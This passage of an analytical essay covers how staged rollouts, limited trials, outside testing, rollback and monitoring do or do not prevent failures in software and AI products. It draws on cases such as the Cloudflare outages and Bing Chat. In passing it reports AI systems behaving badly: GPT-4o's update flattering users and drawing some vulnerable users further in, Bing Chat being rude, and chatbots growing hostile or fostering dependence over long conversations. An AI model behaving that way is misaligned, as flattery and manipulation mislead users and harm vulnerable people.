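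InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026) describes two outages at the network company Cloudflare in late 2025. One lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the other affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes. Both followed changes to settings that reached the whole network almost instantly. Cloudflare already released its software in stages, but it did not do the same for these changes.

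By May 2026, Cloudflare was also releasing most changes to settings in stages, and it said the work would have prevented both outages. That is believable, because the faults broke things immediately and visibly, but it is the company's judgement, not a measured fall in outages. Companies also tend to overhaul their procedures after an unusually bad run, so outages would probably become less frequent even if the new procedures did nothing.

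Cloudflare's experience shows that staging protects only against changes that go through it. xAI had a similar gap in May 2025, when someone changed Grok's instructions without the usual review.

Even crashes can take longer to appear than a short rollout stage lasts. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) uses data on out-of-memory errors from a real trial in which half the devices received a new version of an app. These errors can happen when a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. Some devices may crash within minutes and others only after hours, depending on how people use them. Chatbot failures can be delayed in the same way, as when a chatbot grows hostile over a long conversation or slowly makes a user dependent on it.

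### Why failure rates for software changes don't settle it

The change failure rate, which is the number of failed releases divided by all releases, can mislead when used to compare companies because it doesn't account for how many users each failure reached. DORA, a long-running research programme on software teams, popularised the measure. A company that catches and reverses a faulty change after it reaches 1% of users may record one failed release, the same as a company whose faulty change reached everyone. Better monitoring could even raise the rate, because the company would notice faults it used to miss.

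RedMonk (2025) reports that the change failure rate consistently behaved like an outlier among DORA's measures. In 2024 DORA added the rework rate, the share of releases that are unplanned responses to problems in live use. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) points out that this rate also picks up faults that do not make a release fail immediately. For a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which broke nothing on the first day, it would be a better measure than the change failure rate.

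DORA's 2025 survey found that teams using more AI had more change failures, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*. That result is about using AI to write software, and it doesn't compare ways of releasing it.

There is much less research on releasing AI models in stages. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that studies of staged releases mostly judge software by engagement or system performance. Few deal formally with models whose incoming data keep changing, as when people ask an unchanged model different questions from one week to the next.

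Every team interviewed for *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), a paper on building products with language models, released in stages. Microsoft calls its successive groups of users "rings", and one participant said that releasing to the earliest ring had revealed that a language-model feature was buggy and "not good". So staging can catch a bad AI feature before the public sees it. But because every team interviewed used staging, the paper offers no comparison with teams that didn't.

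### What three limited trials lacked

Bing Chat, AI Overviews and the flattering version of GPT-4o all had limited trials and still failed in public. A trial can be too short, include the wrong people or measure the wrong thing.

Most experiments at 13 organisations ran for two weeks or less, according to earlier research cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). This is usually long enough for business decisions. In a set of 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time.

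The exceptions matter more for AI. Participants said that early and late results are more likely to point in opposite directions when a change affects the quality of content, and that early results can be a poor guide for new products. Facebook once removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more content, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

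GPT-4o's flattery could have worked the same way, pleasing users at first and losing their trust later. But OpenAI's test measured approval and use, so a longer test would have revealed this only if flattery eventually drove people away, and it seems to have drawn some vulnerable users in further. Running the test for a year might only have produced stronger evidence that people liked being flattered.

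The other two trials also had bigger weaknesses than their length. Google had offered AI-written search summaries to volunteers for about a year, and Microsoft had tested forerunners of Bing Chat for more than two years. Google had asked some people to provoke errors, but its trial lacked a crowd looking for absurd answers. It could have better reproduced the conditions of launch week by offering thousands of volunteers a prize for the worst answer they could find.

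Microsoft's trial produced a warning when a user complained on a public forum that the chatbot was rude. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone who could have delayed the launch read the complaint. If no such person did, the trial lacked a way to get complaints from the forum to the people in charge.

The three cases can't show how often trials work, because a trial that stops a bad product usually leaves no public failure to remember.

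### Outside testers, vetoes and a way back

Outside testing can prevent a failure only if testers get access before the launch and have enough time to use the product. The cases suggest that this would sometimes work well. Journalists needed only hours with Google Earth's image tool to make the pictures that led to its removal, and Google could have invited a few of them to try it a week earlier. But the Youth AI Safety Institute needed weeks to test ChatGPT for Teens properly.

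The closest evidence to a measured effect is an uncertain link between clinical studies and fewer recalls of medical AI devices, which reach the market much more slowly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that audits before release may not prevent every incident, partly because people may discover a model's unexpected abilities only after release.

Outsiders can't easily compare developers' own testing either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked for published results for seven leading models on nine common tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness. Only one developer, Anthropic, had published results for more than two of the tests. The others may well have run similar tests privately.

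Someone also needs the power to act on test results. OpenAI's managers released GPT-4o's update despite their testers' doubts, and The Washington Post released its podcasts after most of the scripts had failed in testing. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes a review board for a less dramatic case, in which an A/B test finds no statistically significant change and the team wants to launch. The launch could still cause a loss that the test didn't detect. The board would decide in advance how much expected loss the company will accept, and block launches that exceed it.

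For example, suppose a test's best estimate is that a change has no effect on the share of satisfied users, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected loss, counting improvements as zero loss, is about 0.4 times the standard error, or 0.2 points. If the board's limit were 0.1 points, the team would have to halve the standard error by testing about four times as many people.

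In one version of the proposal, each launch is judged by its worst measure, so a gain in clicks could not offset a loss in safety. The paper also warns that teams may understate their uncertainty to get under the limit. The design is sensible, but the board can protect only what it measures, and OpenAI had no measure of flattery for such a board to use.

Failures are shorter when a company can readily return to an earlier version. Chen and colleagues found that rolling back settings resolved 6.3% of serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, and rolling back software resolved 8.9%. Companies therefore need to keep old versions of both. Cloudflare now goes further, and its systems keep using the last working settings if they can't read the new ones. But these measures don't undo harm that has already happened, and returning to an earlier version helps only if that version was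 better. The earlier version of GPT-4o, for example, was also too flattering.

### Monitoring, and the missing comparison

Monitoring after release should also shorten failures, because a company can learn of them before the press reports them. Microsoft seems to have monitored generative AI less thoroughly than its other services. Chen and colleagues counted about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for the other services.

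*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes closest to linking monitoring with how well companies handle incidents. Companies' internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%) of the 480 incidents the researchers selected from the AI Incident Database. The researchers judged that 87.5% of those 24 at least partly met the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor products after release, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

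That gap is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers judged whether a company had monitored its product partly by how the incident came to light. A company that found an incident through its own monitoring was therefore likely, almost by definition, to be counted as having monitored its product. The 5% is also probably too low for failures in general, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, because faults that companies catch early often stay out of the database. And since the study includes only incidents, it can't show whether companies with better monitoring have fewer of them.

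Other studies also do not make this comparison. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models, surveyed another 86 and analysed 874 incidents. They compared developers' concerns with the kinds of failure that occur, but did not match individual companies' practices to their incident records. According to Sidhu and colleagues, organisations define and report incidents too inconsistently to compare them, which would make such a study difficult.

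Surveys of executives show how large that inconsistency can be. In Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, 95% of 1,500 executives said their company had experienced at least one type of AI incident in two years. In Stanford HAI's survey with the consultancy McKinsey, only 8% of organisations reported any incident in 2025. The Infosys survey counted problems such as inaccurate predictions, while the Stanford HAI survey used the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm.

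Of the organisations that described the effects of their responsible-AI policies in the McKinsey survey, 25% said the policies had reduced incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Yet the share of organisations with an incident was 8% in both years, and those that had incidents tended to report more of them in the second year. Many of the executives who reported a reduction therefore probably did not see one in their own incident counts.

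The Infosys results illustrate another problem, that careful companies look harder for incidents. Companies with higher scores for responsible practice tended to report five or more types of incident, while those with lower scores reported three or fewer. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys reasonably suggests that bigger teams oversee more projects and detect more problems. It also reports that the 25 companies with the best practices lost 39% less money per incident, but 25 companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Infosys scored them against its own standards.

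Size would also distort a comparison of the big AI developers. Incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose almost tenfold after GPT-4's release, compared with the GPT-3.5 period, and Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the millions of users it attracted. A growing developer can therefore have more failures, and more press coverage of them, even while its failure rate falls.

Finally, companies may stage only the launches they consider risky. Suppose a company has 20 risky launches, of which 30% would fail publicly without staging, and 80 routine ones, of which 2% would, and that staging halves a launch's chance of failing. If the company stages only the risky launches, 15% of the staged launches fail and 2% of the others do. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that staging makes failure more than seven times as likely, even though it prevented three failures.

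A company that makes thousands of changes a year could avoid most of these problems by taking changes of similar risk, randomly giving half of them a longer first stage, and counting how many people each fault reached. To compare different companies, researchers would need nearly complete reporting, which is possible in some fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration's systems.

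### Learning from release, and who pays for it

The best argument for releasing early is that some faults appear only in real use. The experiments Spotify reversed support this, and KL and colleagues also say that some faults appear only under real traffic. New York's mayor made a similar argument when he defended the city's chatbot.

But this argument supports a small release better than a large one. A company can learn much more from the first few examples of a fault than from the hundredth, as long as it notices the first few. At full release, the chatbot in the opening example would fail 100 times a day, and by evening the company would be learning nothing new from most of those failures. The argument for a wide release is stronger for attacks like the one on Tay, because a small trial may not attract the attackers. Even then, a company can hire people to attack the product before releasing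 it to the public.

A slow rollout also does harm when the new version is better. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that GPT-5 cut the share of bad chatbot replies about self-harm from 60% to 20%. With about a million such conversations a month in the United States, a month's delay would have meant some 400,000 more bad replies. This is a good reason to release safety repairs faster than new features, although a repair can go wrong too. ChatGPT for Teens, a safety product, named crisis hotlines less often than the version before it.

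The usual objection to early release is that the company learns from it while users are harmed when the product fails. How serious this is depends on the product. A failed Spotify experiment may slightly annoy a listener, while a teenager in a crisis could be harmed far more. Companies also choose which users get changes first. For one of its main systems, Cloudflare sends changes to free customers before paying ones. This makes commercial sense, and a fault should now reach only a small percentage of free customers before the system reverses it, but they still take on more of the risk than paying customers do.

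An opt-in trial is fairer because people can decide whether to accept an unfinished product, but it doesn't protect people harmed by someone else's use of it. The women in Grok's edited pictures and the people in Instagram's generated ones could be harmed without using the feature themselves. If X had released its editing button to 1% of volunteers, those volunteers could still have made undressed images of anyone whose photo they could find.
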